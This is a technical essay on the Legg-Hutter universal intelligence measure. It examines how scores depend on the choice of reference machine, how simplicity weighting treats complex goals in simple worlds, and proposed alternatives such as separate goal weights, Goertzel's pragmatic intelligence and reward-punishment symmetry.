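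Forcing the agent to explore helps. Leike and Hutter cite an agent designed by Lattimore whose average performance approaches the best possible in every computable environment, whichever machine it uses. But it has to take actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It can also meet this standard by entering a trap, where the best possible performance is poor and easy to achieve. Exploration changes only the agent, so Υ still depends on the weights.

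### What happens to the scores

If AIXI uses a dogmatic prior for a policy that does badly on another machine, AIXI's Υ score on that machine can be arbitrarily close to the minimum. The minimum is slightly above 0 because some environments give every agent some reward.

The same can happen if AIXI stays as it is and the measure changes. Leike and Hutter put nearly all the weight on an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to no reward forever and any other first action leads to maximum reward forever. With 99.9% of the weight there, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while every agent that takes a different first action scores at least 0.999.

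Conversely, any computable policy, even doing nothing, can come arbitrarily close to the highest possible score on some machine. The dogmatic prior achieves this by limiting what other agents can score. For doing nothing, it puts most of the weight on an environment that punishes action. Doing nothing may still earn little, but hardly any agent can earn more. Putting nearly all the weight on an environment that rewards doing nothing would bring the score itself close to 1.

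The ranking on any given machine is a mathematical fact, although Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective". Their results refute the idea that the choice of machine is only a technical detail.

### Can the bad machines be excluded?

One objection is that nobody would use such machines, and Leike and Hutter agree that both are unnatural. The indifference machine has no program of m bits or fewer, so for a lifetime of a million steps even the simplest environment needs a program of more than a million bits. The tie also lasts only m steps, and agents that live longer can differ afterwards.

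A rule that excludes these machines is harder to state. Hibbard reports that Legg and Hutter discussed limiting the complexity of the reference machine. This would exclude a machine whose description must contain an intricate environment, but Leike and Hutter's estimates suggest that it would not exclude their indifference machine. Describing that machine on an ordinary one takes a fixed number of bits plus a description of m, and a number like one million has a very short description.

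One could also require that the ordinary machine be easy to run on the new one. This excludes the indifference machine when m is large, because every ordinary program needs m extra bits. The dogmatic machine is still allowed, because ordinary programs need only about −log2 ε extra bits on it, or about 10 bits when ε is 1/1,000. If the favoured policy is also simple, such as doing nothing, the dogmatic machine meets both requirements unless the limits are very strict.

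Leike and Hutter point out the further problem that both requirements compare the new machine with an ordinary one, which someone has to choose first.

### The search for a natural machine

In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller tried to avoid that first choice by comparing all machines with one another. His example starts with an ordinary machine and a string of a million coin tosses. He defines a bad machine that prints this string when given the program 0. When given a 1 followed by a program for the ordinary machine, it runs that program. If coin tosses choose the program, the probability of printing the string rises from about 2^-1,000,000 on the ordinary machine to more than 1/2 on the bad one.

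The bad machine can imitate the ordinary one after reading a single bit, but the ordinary one needs about a million bits to imitate the bad one. Müller therefore imagined feeding random bits to a machine, which would then imitate a second machine, then a third, and so on. If the share of time spent on each machine settled to a fixed value, that value would measure how natural the machine was.

The process does not settle down. Müller constructed an endless chain of machines in which each imitates the next with a probability that quickly approaches 1. Once the process enters this chain, it has at least a 28% chance of never leaving, and in the long run the share of time it spends on any particular machine falls to zero.

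The process does settle down for some smaller sets of machines, but none of these sets is uniquely natural. If we take such a set and rename the outputs by a computable rule, for example by exchanging every 0 and 1, the new set works just as well. Müller argues that, because of this ambiguity, every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine will fail. Similarly, a physicist can list the positions of a gas's particles before their velocities or the other way round, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer either order. This is a strong argument against a purely mathematical solution, but it does not rule out choosing a machine on other grounds.

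Averaging over machines does not remove the dependence on language either. In *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, Young (2026) gives every universal machine some weight and averages their priors for predicting sequences. He proves that the average is always the prior of some single universal machine, so choosing the weights amounts to choosing a machine.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) instead proposes that everyone agree on the same minimal machine as a Schelling point, an option people settle on because they expect others to do so. The machine should be accessible from physics and keep the constants in the theory's guarantees small. People could still write programs in other languages, but the length of the interpreter would count toward the length of the program. Such an agreement would make published Υ scores comparable, but it would not show that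 the environments with short programs on that machine are the ones that matter.

Hibbard suggests writing environments in an ordinary programming language with built-in arithmetic, because numbers are how people best describe the physical world. He would also set lower and upper limits on program length to prevent a few very short programs from dominating the score. But the measure would then no longer be neutral about what the world is like. Sterkenburg suspects that every argument for a natural machine has this problem, since such arguments look very much like arguments for a particular set of assumptions about the data.

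### What holds on every machine

Another response is to keep only the conclusions that do not depend on the choice of universal machine. *Realism about the external world* (2026) does this for a theory built on algorithmic probability, counting a statement as a prediction only if it holds for every universal machine.

Some facts about Υ hold whichever machine is used. The version of AIXI that uses that machine scores highest, no computable agent equals its score, and some computable agents come arbitrarily close to it.

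If two agents' rewards differ in any environment, which one ranks higher depends on the universal machine used to measure simplicity. Each agent beats the other in some computable environment, and Hibbard's construction can produce a machine that gives nearly all the weight to either environment.

A weaker guarantee holds when two machines can each simulate the other with a short program. If K differs by at most c bits between them, each term in the sum that defines Υ, and hence the total, changes by a factor of at most 2^c. If one agent scores more than 4^c times as high as another on one machine, it also scores higher on the other machine.

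However, this guarantee helps little, because agents' scores are never far enough apart. An environment that gives every agent the maximum reward has a short program. If that program is 20 bits long, every agent scores between 2^-20 and 1, so one agent's score can be at most 2^20, or 4^10, times another's. The guarantee therefore covers no pair of agents once c reaches 10 bits, and an interpreter for an ordinary programming language is far longer than that.

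## Does a simplicity weighting penalise complex goals in simple worlds?

Whichever reference machine is used, an environment's weight depends on the length of one program that specifies both a world and a goal. Legg and Hutter made the goal part of the environment without working out how the world and the goal share that length. The answer follows from the chain rule, a standard theorem about Kolmogorov complexity. Complex goals do weigh less, because within a single world each extra bit in a goal's shortest description halves the weight. But complex goals vastly outnumber simple ones, and together they keep enough weight to affect agents' scores.

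### One world with two goals

Two examples from Legg and Hutter use the simplest possible world, in which the agent has two actions and always sees the same thing. In the first, the agent earns a reward of 2^-k in round k if its action differs from its previous one. The second imitates a playground slide. The agent can rest at the bottom and earn 2^-(k+4), or climb for no reward and then earn 2^-k by sliding down in the next round.

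The slide affects only the agent's rewards, not what it sees, so it belongs to the goal, though most people would call it part of the world. The two environments therefore differ only in their goals, which account for any difference in the length of their programs. The slide probably takes longer to specify, because the program has to keep track of whether the agent is at the top. If that takes 10 more bits, the slide has about a thousandth of the weight of the other environment.

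### The chain rule

For a world ν and a goal g, the chain rule is

K(ν, g) = K(ν) + K(g | ν*) + O(1)

The left side is the length of the shortest joint description. On the right, ν* is the shortest program for the world, and K(g | ν*) is the length of the shortest program that produces the goal from the input ν*. The term O(1) means the two sides differ by at most a fixed number of bits, which depends on the reference machine but not on the world or the goal.

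The environment's weight is therefore roughly 2^-K(ν) multiplied by 2^-K(g | ν*). This resembles how the probability of two events both occurring is the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second given the first.

Suppose one goal takes 5 bits to describe given the world, and another takes 40. The world is the same, so K(ν) cancels out, and the environment with the 40-bit goal gets about 2^35 (34 billion) times less weight. If the rule's fixed error can be up to 10 bits in either direction for each goal, the true ratio is between 2^15 and 2^55. This error hardly matters for goals that differ by thousands of bits.

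The easy half of the proof starts with ν* followed by the shortest program that produces g from it. A prefix machine can detect where ν* ends, so the two programs and a few fixed instructions form a joint description. The shortest joint description cannot be longer than this one.

The other half shows that no joint description can be much shorter. The proof in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* starts with the total weight of all the goals in one world. A computer can approximate this total from below by running every program and noting which ones output the world together with some goal. By Kraft's inequality, the totals for all worlds add up to at most 1. The weighting 2^-K gives every object at least a fixed fraction of what any weighting with these two properties gives it, so the goals in a world have a combined weight of at most a constant times 2^-K(ν).

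Each goal's share of 2^-K(ν) can then be used as its weight given the world. The shares add up to no more than a constant, so a goal with a share of 2^-s gets a description of about s bits. The program needs K(ν) to calculate the shares, and it can get K(ν) from the length of ν*.

This is why the rule uses ν* rather than ν. Grünwald and Vitányi explain in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2008) that the shortest program for an object contains the same information as the object together with its complexity, and that no general procedure can calculate the complexity from the object alone. Andrey Kolmogorov and Leonid Levin first proved a version of the rule whose error grows with the logarithm of the complexity. *The Informational Cost of Structure* (2026) notes that using the shortest program keeps the error constant. This is a considerable improvement for weights, because the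 base-2 logarithm of 1,000 is about 10, and an error of 10 bits changes a weight by a factor of about a thousand.

The proof also shows that the total weight of the goals in a world is at most a constant times 2^-K(ν). The total cannot be much less, because a trivial goal such as "never give a reward" adds only a few bits to any world's description. A world with many complex goals therefore has no more total weight than an equally simple world with few.

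The rule applies only to finite strings, such as the table of rewards for a run of fixed length. If a run never ends, a goal has infinitely many values, and no program can check that another program gets all of them right. The rule still applies to the text of a program for the world and the text of a program for the goal. Two weaker bounds hold even without switching to program texts. Up to a constant, the shortest program for an environment is at least as long as the shortest program for its goal alone, and at most as long as the shortest programs for the world and the goal combined.

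### Why simple worlds are the worst case

A goal can be shorter to describe in one world than in another, because the program for the world may already contain part of what the goal requires. Grünwald and Vitányi define the information that one object contains about another as the number of bits it saves in describing the other. The chain rule limits this saving:

K(g | ν*) ≥ K(g) − K(ν) − O(1)

The shortest joint description of a world ν and a goal g also describes the goal if we ignore the world, so K(g) is at most K(ν, g) plus a constant. By the chain rule, K(ν, g) is about K(ν) + K(g | ν), so K(g | ν) is at least about K(g) − K(ν). A 20-bit world can therefore shorten a goal's description by at most about 20 bits, and a 1,000-bit goal still needs at least about 980 bits there.

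One version of the Two Coins Game rewards correct guesses only in rounds marked "yes" on a patternless list of a thousand entries. Knowing how the coins behave doesn't shorten the description of the list, because the tosses contain no information about it. If the coins take 100 bits to specify, the joint description of the world and the goal takes about 1,100 bits.

If the world also has a lamp that lights up in exactly the rounds marked "yes", the goal can be "reward correct guesses when the lamp is on", which might take only 10 bits given this world. But the world's program must now contain the list to control the lamp. The complexity has moved from the goal to the world, so the joint description still has about 1,100 bits and the environment has about the same weight as before.

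Simple worlds are the worst case for complex goals only relative to other goals in the same world. A complex goal has far less weight than the others in a simple world, and it may have nearly as much in a complex world, though only because every goal there has little weight. In any world, an environment with goal g has a weight of at most about 2^-K(g).

The weighting also penalises complexity equally in goals and worlds. If we count only the bits needed to specify a goal once its world is known, a 50-bit world with a 50-bit goal has a weight of 2^-100, the same as a 90-bit world with a 10-bit goal.

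The weighting depends on the complexity of the rule, not of the rewards it produces. Suppose the lamp follows a fresh coin toss in each round instead of a fixed list. The rewarded rounds are as irregular as before, but the program only has to specify the odds of the toss, so the environment takes about 110 bits instead of 1,100. A goal that refers to something the agent can see may therefore be very simple even if the rewards from one run look patternless.

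Only histories that can occur add to a goal's length. In the world where the lamp follows the list, the rules "reward correct guesses when the lamp is on" and "reward correct guesses in the rounds on the list" differ only in histories that never occur, such as one in which the lamp lights up in a round marked "no". The two rules therefore give every agent the same rewards, and the program can use whichever is shorter.

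However, a history can occur if some sequence of actions leads to it, even a foolish one. Suppose a chess environment gave a different small reward, with no pattern, for each of a thousand ways to lose in the first ten moves. Its program would have to list all thousand rewards, even though a good player would never receive one.

### Many light goals can have a heavy total

Each complex goal has very little weight, but there are very many of them. Suppose a goal depends on an n-bit code and the rest of the environment is fixed. Bauwens and Shen (2012) state in *Complexity of complexity and strings with maximal plain and prefix Kolmogorov complexity* that an n-bit string has a complexity of at most n + K(n), up to a constant, and that most such strings come close to this maximum.

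The term K(n) appears because a program on a prefix machine has to indicate where it ends. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) shows that n bits plus a constant cannot be enough for every string of length n, because the weights of all strings would then add up to infinity. The program therefore has to specify both the code and its length.

Specifying a length takes few bits. A standard method described by Grünwald and Vitányi uses about log n + 2 log log n + 1 bits, with logarithms to base 2, which is roughly 18 for n = 1,000. If K(1,000) is 18, a typical 1,000-bit code has a weight of about 2^-1018. But there are 2^1000 codes, so together they weigh about

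2^1000 × 2^-1018 = 2^-18

or one part in 262,000. In general, the codes of length n weigh about 2^-K(n) together. The instructions that turn a code into rewards reduce the weight of each code and the total by the same factor.

The total weight shrinks very slowly as the codes get longer. For million-bit codes, the same method needs about 30 bits to specify the length, so the total is at least about 2^-30. A typical million-bit goal has almost no weight even compared with a typical 1,000-bit goal, but the total weights of the two families differ by a factor of only about 4,000.

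Within a family, nearly all codes have nearly the same weight. Bauwens and Shen cite Gregory Chaitin's theorem that the number of n-bit strings whose complexity is k bits below the maximum is at most a constant times 2^(n−k). The fraction of codes that are 10 bits simpler than the maximum is therefore at most about that constant divided by a thousand.

But the exceptions can have very large weights. Describing a code of 1,000 zeros takes little more than the number 1,000, so that code alone has about as much weight as all the patternless codes combined. The simplicity weighting therefore acts like an equal weighting of all the codes, with a lot of extra weight for those that follow a pattern.

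Υ also includes an environment that chooses a 1,000-bit code by coin tosses at the start and keeps it for the whole run. Its program must specify the number 1,000 but no particular code, so its weight is also about 2^-18, not counting the fixed instructions. An agent's expected reward in this one simple environment exactly equals its average reward over all 2^1000 codes.

### When complex goals separate agents

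A family of goals can have weight without affecting the ranking of agents. If all agents earn the same average reward across the family, it adds the same amount to every score.

The largest families have this effect. If all ways of assigning each history a reward of 0 or 1 have equal weight, all agents tie, as in the earlier example with a coin toss for every history.

A lock that gives no clues is a less extreme case. The goal is to enter a 20-bit code, the agent tries one complete code in each round, and only the correct one earns a reward. If all codes are equally likely, an agent that makes 1,000 different guesses has a 1,000 in 1,048,576 chance, or about 0.1%, of opening the lock. The order of the guesses makes no difference. An agent that repeats wrong guesses can do worse, but none can do better. These goals are needle functions, so with equal weights they meet Everitt and colleagues'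 condition for a tie.

The simplicity weighting helps an agent that tries codes such as 000…0 early, but it gives no useful guidance about patternless ones.

Now suppose the same 20-bit code is a sequence that the agent guesses one bit at a time. Each correct guess earns 1 and each wrong guess earns 0, and the same sequence starts again after 20 rounds. Each bit has only two possible values, so the agent can work it out from the reward even after a wrong guess. A learner that remembers its rewards gets half of the bits right on average in the first pass and all of them after that. A reward-blind agent still averages half in every pass. The table shows their expected rewards if all sequences are equally likely.

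| Passes | Maximum | Learner | Reward-blind agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| 10 | 200 | 190 | 100 |

Every agent ties in the first pass, so the learner's advantage comes entirely from repetition.

The codes for the lock and the sequence are equally complex, and each family contains about a million goals. The families affect the ranking differently because the agent gets usable feedback on every bit of the sequence, while a wrong guess at the lock rules out only one code.

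A small change to the lock has a similar effect. Suppose it displays how many of the 20 bits in each guess are correct. The agent can then change one bit at a time, see whether the number goes up or down, and open the lock within 21 guesses. Without the display, it would need about 524,000 on average. Learning, which was almost useless before, is now decisive. This change adds only a few bits to the environment's description because, although the code now affects both the world (through the display) and the goal, a joint description has to contain it only once.

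We can also compare the learner with a specialist that has memorised one patternless sequence and always plays it. In the game with two passes, we divide the rewards by 40 to keep the total within the bound. Suppose the whole family has weight 2^-100 and each sequence has weight 2^-120. On its own sequence, the specialist earns 1 and the learner averages 0.75, so the specialist gains about 0.25 × 2^-120 over the learner. But across the family, the specialist averages 0.5 and the learner still averages 0.75, so the specialist loses 0.25 × 2^-100, which is about a million times its gain.

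Under a simplicity weighting, an agent gets almost no credit for being good at one particular complex goal, but it can get much more for being able to learn any goal in a large family.

### Complexity and difficulty

Complex goals are not always difficult, which makes a penalty on them harder to criticise. Legg and Hutter call a problem difficult if its simplest good solution is complex. By this definition, their example of a complex environment that always gives the maximum reward is easy.

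By the chain rule, most of that environment's complexity comes from its world, which takes a very long program to specify. The goal, "always give the maximum reward", adds only a few bits. The environment's small weight does not affect the ranking, because every agent earns the same reward in it.

A complex goal in a simple world can be as easy to achieve as a simple goal. Suppose an agent chooses between two buttons in each round. The left button always gives a larger reward, but the sizes of the rewards come from a patternless list. Always pressing the left button is optimal, even though the list makes the environment's program long.

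Legg and Hutter weight environments by complexity because an agent applies Occam's razor to hypotheses about its whole environment, including parts that turn out to be irrelevant to reward. Weighting environments by difficulty would require knowing the best solutions before setting the weights.

Complexity and difficulty are connected in one direction, though, because a simple game of fixed length always has a simple solution. A program can contain the whole environment, work through every possible future and choose the best action, and it will be only slightly longer than the environment's own program. Running it could take an enormous amount of time. Chess, for example, has short rules, so a short program could play it perfectly with enough time. Chess is hard in practice because it requires so much calculation, which K does not measure.

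If the simplest good solution to such a game takes 1,000 bits, the environment must take about 1,000 bits too, so its weight is at most about 2^-1000. Under Legg and Hutter's definition of difficulty, Υ therefore gives every very difficult game very little weight. In a simple world, a game can be difficult in this sense only if its goal is complex.

But many complex goals are not difficult. When the 20-bit sequence is played ten times, a short learning program earns 95% of the maximum, whatever the sequence is. By contrast, with the lock that gives no clues and a limit of 1,000 guesses, a program needs about 10 of the code's 20 bits built in to have a good chance, because no agent could learn them from the lock in time. That leaves 1,024 possibilities, nearly all of which the program can try.

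### Is the penalty a fault?

The penalty does little harm to Υ as a measure of the ability to learn. An agent can get a patternless code right only by guessing it, learning it from feedback or happening to have it built in. A lucky guess or a built-in code is weak evidence of intelligence, and it adds little to the agent's Υ score. The ability to learn the code adds much more, because it helps with every code in the family.

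Υ also doesn't subtract anything for success at a complex goal. If two agents behave identically except that one is also good at chess, that agent scores higher, if only slightly. Pursuing a complex goal lowers an agent's score only when the agent has to give something up for it. For example, if an engineer can use a machine's limited memory either for chess openings or for learning simple patterns, learning the patterns would usually give a higher Υ.

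The penalty is a more serious problem for anyone who cares about particular complex goals. Suppose someone wants to know which of two agents would run a hospital better. Describing the goal, including patients' needs, the law and the budget, could take many thousands of bits. That environment has so little weight that the agents' performance in it hardly affects their scores.

The family argument helps less here, because the goals of a hospital are neither simple nor patternless. An equal average over all goals of the same length is almost entirely over goals nobody would have. A program could pick out a narrower family, such as the goals human institutions tend to have, and the agents' performance on that family would be more informative. But the program would have to describe those institutions, and if this took 5,000 bits, the whole family would weigh only about 2^-5000.

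An agent that learns well from rewards may still run the hospital better than one that does not. A high Υ is some evidence of this if the hospital provides the same kind of feedback as the sequence. If a serious mistake becomes visible only after years, the task is more like the lock, and a high Υ is much weaker evidence.

### Agents with goals of their own

All the goals considered so far belong to the environment. An agent may also have a built-in goal, which it pursues whatever the rewards are. The complexity of that goal does not enter the formula, because K measures the complexity of the environment, not of the agent. The goal affects the agent's score only through the reward that pursuing it happens to earn.

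Deep Blue's built-in goal is to win at chess. Suppose one environment gives a reward of 1 for each game won and another gives 1 for each game lost, with the total scaled to stay within the bound. The environments are otherwise identical, and the two goals take about the same number of bits to describe, so the environments have similar weights. Deep Blue would play to win in both. Against a weak opponent, it would get nearly the maximum reward in the first and almost none in the second. An agent that learned which results were rewarded could do well in both after a few games.

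Legg and Hutter make a similar comparison between Deep Blue and Garry Kasparov. If the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless without human help. They regard Deep Blue's low score as correct, since it is too inflexible to have general intelligence. This is reasonable if intelligence includes adapting to new goals, but it also means that Υ can't measure how well an agent achieves its own goals. A machine that pursued an intricate goal of its own with great skill, and ignored its rewards, would get credit only in environments that rewarded the same behaviour.

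An agent with a goal of its own can still score highly if it also collects rewards. One person might play the Two Coins Game only to pay for a holiday, and another because they enjoy winning. If they make the same guesses, they have the same Υ.

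## What happens if goals are weighted separately from worlds?

Legg and Hutter conceded that a more accurate framework would keep the goal apart from the environment. A measure built that way needs one set of weights for worlds and another for the goals within each world. If w(ν) is the weight of a world ν, and γ(g, ν) is the weight of a goal g in that world, an agent's score is

Σ w(ν) γ(g, ν) V(π, ν, g)

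where the sum runs over all worlds and goals, and V is the agent's expected total reward.

Υ nearly has this form already. By the chain rule, its weights are w(ν) = 2^-K(ν) and γ(g, ν) = 2^-K(g | ν*), up to a constant factor. Separating the two weights therefore changes nothing by itself, but it lets us replace γ without changing the weights of the worlds.

### Equal weights for all goals

Giving every goal the same weight stops penalising complex goals. But if rewards may depend on the whole history, it also makes all agents score the same again, no matter how the worlds are weighted.

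Spreading only part of the weight evenly does not help either. Suppose that, in each world, 99% of the weight is spread evenly over all goals for a ten-round run and 1% goes to simple goals. All agents score the same on the 99%, so the other 1% determines the ranking, and the evenly spread part only shrinks the differences between their scores. A measure has to weight some goals more than others to separate agents.

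### Equal weights for goals based on states

One way to do that is to exclude most goals and weight the rest equally. If the reward depends only on the state of the world and the agent can return to earlier states, learners do better even when simpler goals get no extra weight. In the earlier example, the switching agent averaged 2 and the other agent 1.5.

A larger example has four rooms, each of which always pays 0 or always pays 1. The agent can enter any room in each round, and the 16 possible goals have equal weight. A learner that tries new rooms until one pays, and then stays there, earns an average of about 8.7 in total over ten rounds. An agent that ignores rewards averages 5. With 1,000 rooms, a patternless list of paying rooms would have the same weight as "every room pays", so this scheme does remove the penalty on complex goals.

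But someone has to decide what counts as a state. If the state includes a clock, room A in round 3 and room A in round 4 are different states with separate rewards, so no state recurs and all agents tie again. If the state is only the agent's latest action, the scheme leaves out Legg and Hutter's game that rewards an action for differing from the previous one.

We can include more goals by letting the reward depend on the last k actions, or on all the actions so far if there have been fewer than k. Suppose there are two actions and the agent always sees the same thing. In a run of k rounds or fewer, each reward depends on a sequence of actions that has not occurred before, so all agents tie. In a run of k + 1 rounds, an agent can take the same action for the first k rounds. If round k brings a reward, repeating the action brings another, and if not, the agent can switch. This raises its chance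 of a reward in the last round from 1/2 to 3/4. Learning therefore helps only if the run is longer than the history on which the goals depend.

Equal weights also depend on how one describes the possible goals. For example, according to the forum post *measuring intelligence and reverse engineering goals*, an even spread of goals described in terms of quantum mechanics might look, to someone who thinks in Newton's terms, like a strong preference for very specific arrangements of matter. In chess, the board position is a fairly natural choice of state, but a hospital has no equally obvious one.

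### Weighting goals by their own complexity

Another option is to give each goal the weight 2^-K(g), whatever world it is in. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as starting with the assumption that simpler environments and simpler reward functions are exponentially more likely. That description fits separate weights as well as joint ones. The two schemes differ when the world and the goal share information, which is the number of bits that a joint description saves:

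K(ν) + K(g) − K(ν, g)

Suppose a world takes 60 bits to describe, including a 30-bit code that opens a door. The goal takes 40 bits to describe, and gives a small reward for each correct bit of a 30-bit code typed on a keypad and a large reward for getting through the door. If the keypad and the door use the same code, the joint description includes it only once, so it takes 60 + 40 − 30 = 70 bits and the environment has a weight of 2^-70. If the world and the goal are weighted separately, the environment's weight is 2^-60 × 2^-40 = 2^-100, about a billion times less.

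Weighting goals separately from worlds affects which agents do well. For example, an agent might learn the code from the keypad and then try it on the door. There are about a billion possible codes, and we can assume nearly all are patternless. Under separate weights, every pairing of a door code with a keypad code weighs about the same, and the two codes match in only one pairing in a billion. So trying the keypad's code on the door earns almost no credit.

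Under joint weights, the 2^30 matching pairs weigh 2^-70 each, or 2^-40 together. The roughly 2^60 pairs that don't match weigh 2^-100 each, or about 2^-40 together. The code from the keypad now opens the door in about half of the cases by weight. Joint weighting thus rewards agents for expecting the goal and the world to be connected. This expectation seems reasonable for animals, whose hunger evolved in a world that contained food, but it is still an assumption about which goals agents will face.

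Weighting goals separately from worlds does not help complex goals in simple worlds. A joint description of a goal and a world is never much longer than two separate ones, so separating them cannot raise an environment's weight by more than a constant factor. It can only remove the saving from describing them together, which is small when the world is simple.

### Scaling the weights within each world

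Scaling the goal weights so that they add up to 1 in every world would change each weight by at most a constant factor. The chain rule already keeps the total weight of a world's goals within a constant factor of 2^-K(ν), so having many simple goals can raise a world's total weight by at most a constant factor.

If the goals in a 60-bit world have a total weight of 2^-63, for example, scaling multiplies each goal's weight by 8. A goal that weighed 34 billion times less than another in the same world still does. The scaling factor may vary between worlds, which could change the ranking of two agents with very similar scores. Scaling also makes the weights harder to approximate, because a computer can approximate the total only from below. As it finds more goals, its estimate of any one goal's share can fall as well as rise.

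*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) criticises Υ because environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less almost completely determine an agent's score, although nearly all environments are more complex than that. The criticism is fair for individual environments, but large families of complex ones can together keep more weight than it suggests. No other weighting could fully meet the criticism. If 2^1000 goals share a total weight of at most 1, their average weight is at most 2^-1000, so a measure can give more than a negligible weight to only some complex goals.

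### Choosing the goals that matter

Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, lets the person using the measure decide which goals to favour. He wanted a definition closer to the intelligence of humans and practical AI systems, which combine some universality with specialisation for particular environments and goals. He called it pragmatic general intelligence. His later *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) gives a formula that, with the symbols used above, is

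Π(π) = Σ w(ν) γ(g, ν) τ(g, ν, T) V(π, ν, g, T)

The sum runs over worlds, goals and time intervals T, and V is now the expected total reward during the interval. The factor τ is 1 if it makes sense to judge the goal over an interval of that length, and 0 otherwise. For chess, τ could be 0 for two moves and 1 for a whole game.

In *Toward a General Model of Human-Like General Intelligence*, Goertzel and Monroe explain that the aim was to allow other measures of complexity, including ones whose weights do not fall exponentially, and to treat the complexity of the goal and of the environment in a more balanced way. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* adds that the formula captures the idea of achieving complex goals in complex environments. Whether it does depends on the weights, because if γ is 2^-K(g), simple goals get more weight, as they do in Υ.

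The hospital's goal took so many bits to describe that it hardly affected Υ. Now that we can choose the weights, we can fix this by giving the hospital a tenth of the total. If agent A scores 0.4 there and 0.6 on average elsewhere, while agent B scores 0.9 there and 0.5 elsewhere, A wins by 0.58 to 0.54. But if the hospital gets a fifth of the weight, B wins by 0.58 to 0.56, so the ranking depends on a weight that the formula doesn't determine.

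Goertzel also gave his agents the goal itself as an input, along with the rewards. In the earlier example with two actions, two steps and 64 equally weighted goals, every agent averaged a total reward of 1. An agent that knows the goal before it acts can pick the best path and averages about 1.59. Equal weights therefore no longer force the no-free-lunch tie, which depended on the agents not knowing the goal. But a dog or a cat cannot read a description of its goal, which is why Legg and Hutter used rewards alone. Such descriptions can also be very long. With 20 steps instead of two, a patternless goal would have about two million entries.

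*The General Theory of General Intelligence* also describes a version that divides the reward by the computing resources the agent uses. An agent that earns 0.8 with four units of computing scores 0.2, while one that earns 0.5 with one unit scores 0.5. Enormous look-up tables, which Legg and Hutter were willing to call intelligent, would score poorly if they used a lot of memory. Another measure, intellectual breadth, is how evenly an agent's success is spread over different contexts. An agent that does equally well in eight equally weighted contexts and earns nothing elsewhere has a breadth of 3 bits, while one that succeeds in a single context has a breadth of 0. Breadth doesn't depend on the level of success, so an agent that does equally poorly in all eight contexts also has a breadth of 3 bits.

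A principle for setting the weights would make them less arbitrary. Goertzel (2009), in *Toward a General Theory of General Intelligence*, suggests measuring the simplicity of a goal or environment by how easily agents with bodies could communicate it within a community. Fetching a cup might then count as simple because one person can show another what to do, even though a program that recognises cups is long. This gives more weight to the kinds of goals that people have. But Goertzel and Monroe acknowledge that the result always depends on who defines the measure of complexity. They add that much of intelligence may consist of finding the right language for describing the world. If so, a measure that fixes the language in advance leaves out part of the intelligence it is meant to assess.

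*Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) mentions a more modest adjustment, making the complexity measure conditional on knowledge about the world. For example, programs could consult an encyclopaedia without its length counting towards theirs. If this shortened the description of the hospital from 5,000 bits to 500, the hospital's weight would rise by a factor of 2^4500, though it would still be tiny. This amounts to choosing a reference machine with the encyclopaedia built in. It leaves less room for tailoring than setting every weight by hand, since the only choice is what the encyclopaedia includes.

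### Treating each goal and its opposite alike

Giving all goals equal weight produces a tie, but giving equal weight only to each goal and its opposite does not. In *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, Alexander and Hutter (2021) allow rewards from −1 to 1, so environments can punish agents as well as reward them. On an ordinary reference machine, reversing the sign of every reward takes only a short instruction, so an environment and its opposite have similar but not necessarily equal weights.

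To make an environment and its opposite equally complex, Alexander and Hutter modify the programming language so that every program must begin with one of two one-bit keywords, POS or NEG. POS leaves the program's environment unchanged, and NEG reverses every reward in it. Swapping the keywords turns any program for an environment into an equally long program for its opposite, so the two have the same K.

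The table shows the total reward over three rounds for a simple goal and its opposite. The learner starts with action L and switches if it receives a punishment. The third agent behaves as the learner would if it mistook rewards for punishments and vice versa.

| Agent | L gives 1, R gives −1 | L gives −1, R gives 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always L | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Learner | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Learner that confuses the two | −1 | −3 | −2 |

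Alexander and Hutter prove that this pattern holds in general. On a symmetric machine, making an agent mistake rewards for punishments and punishments for rewards flips the sign of its Υ. A reward-blind agent behaves the same after this change, so its Υ equals its own negative and must be 0.

This prevents a reward-blind agent from scoring well just because rewarding the action it happens to take has a slightly shorter description in the chosen language. It also gives Deep Blue, if it plays to win regardless of the rewards, exactly the same score as a machine that presses one key forever. That suits a measure of learning, but it gives no credit for skill an agent already has.

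The same method can produce a machine on which the names of the actions don't matter. If swapping L and R for the whole run never changes an environment's complexity, always choosing L scores the same as always choosing R. Some agents still score higher than others, unlike on Leike and Hutter's indifference machine, because agents can adapt to a swap that lasts for the whole run.

Even a symmetric machine can give most of the weight to any chosen environment and its opposite, and Alexander and Hutter do this in one of their examples. They suggest that this freedom could be useful, since a language in which chess is easy to program would give a measure of chess intelligence.

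Alexander and Hutter also consider using the absolute value of Υ. The confused learner in the table averages −2, but it must be as good at telling the two goals apart as the learner that averages 2. Similarly, someone who gets every question wrong on a true-or-false test probably knows the answers. They regard Υ as a measure of performance and its absolute value as a measure of the ability to push rewards to either extreme, and consider both measures valid.

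### Judging agents by their own goals

An agent may also have a goal unrelated to its rewards. *measuring intelligence and reverse engineering goals* points out that it would be a mistake to call a machine stupid for making few staples if it is brilliant at making paperclips. The post proposes judging agents by how well they obtain what is useful for almost any goal, such as energy. This is also a way of choosing which goals count, since an agent that wanted to shut itself down as soon as possible would score badly even if it succeeded at once.

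Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, leave the choice of goal entirely to the user. They replace the sum of rewards with a utility function that assigns a value to each whole history. Environments then need to produce only observations, and the weight 2^-K applies only to environments. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space Time Embedded Intelligence*, had already used a similar arrangement with a utility function chosen for the task and separate weights for environments.

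The complexity of the goal now has no effect on its weight, because there is only one goal. Someone who cares about a hospital can use expected utility to rank agents by how well they would run it, averaged over simple and complex worlds. But this ranking no longer measures general ability, because it depends on the goal. If the utility u lies between 0 and 1, replacing it with 1 − u reverses the ranking.

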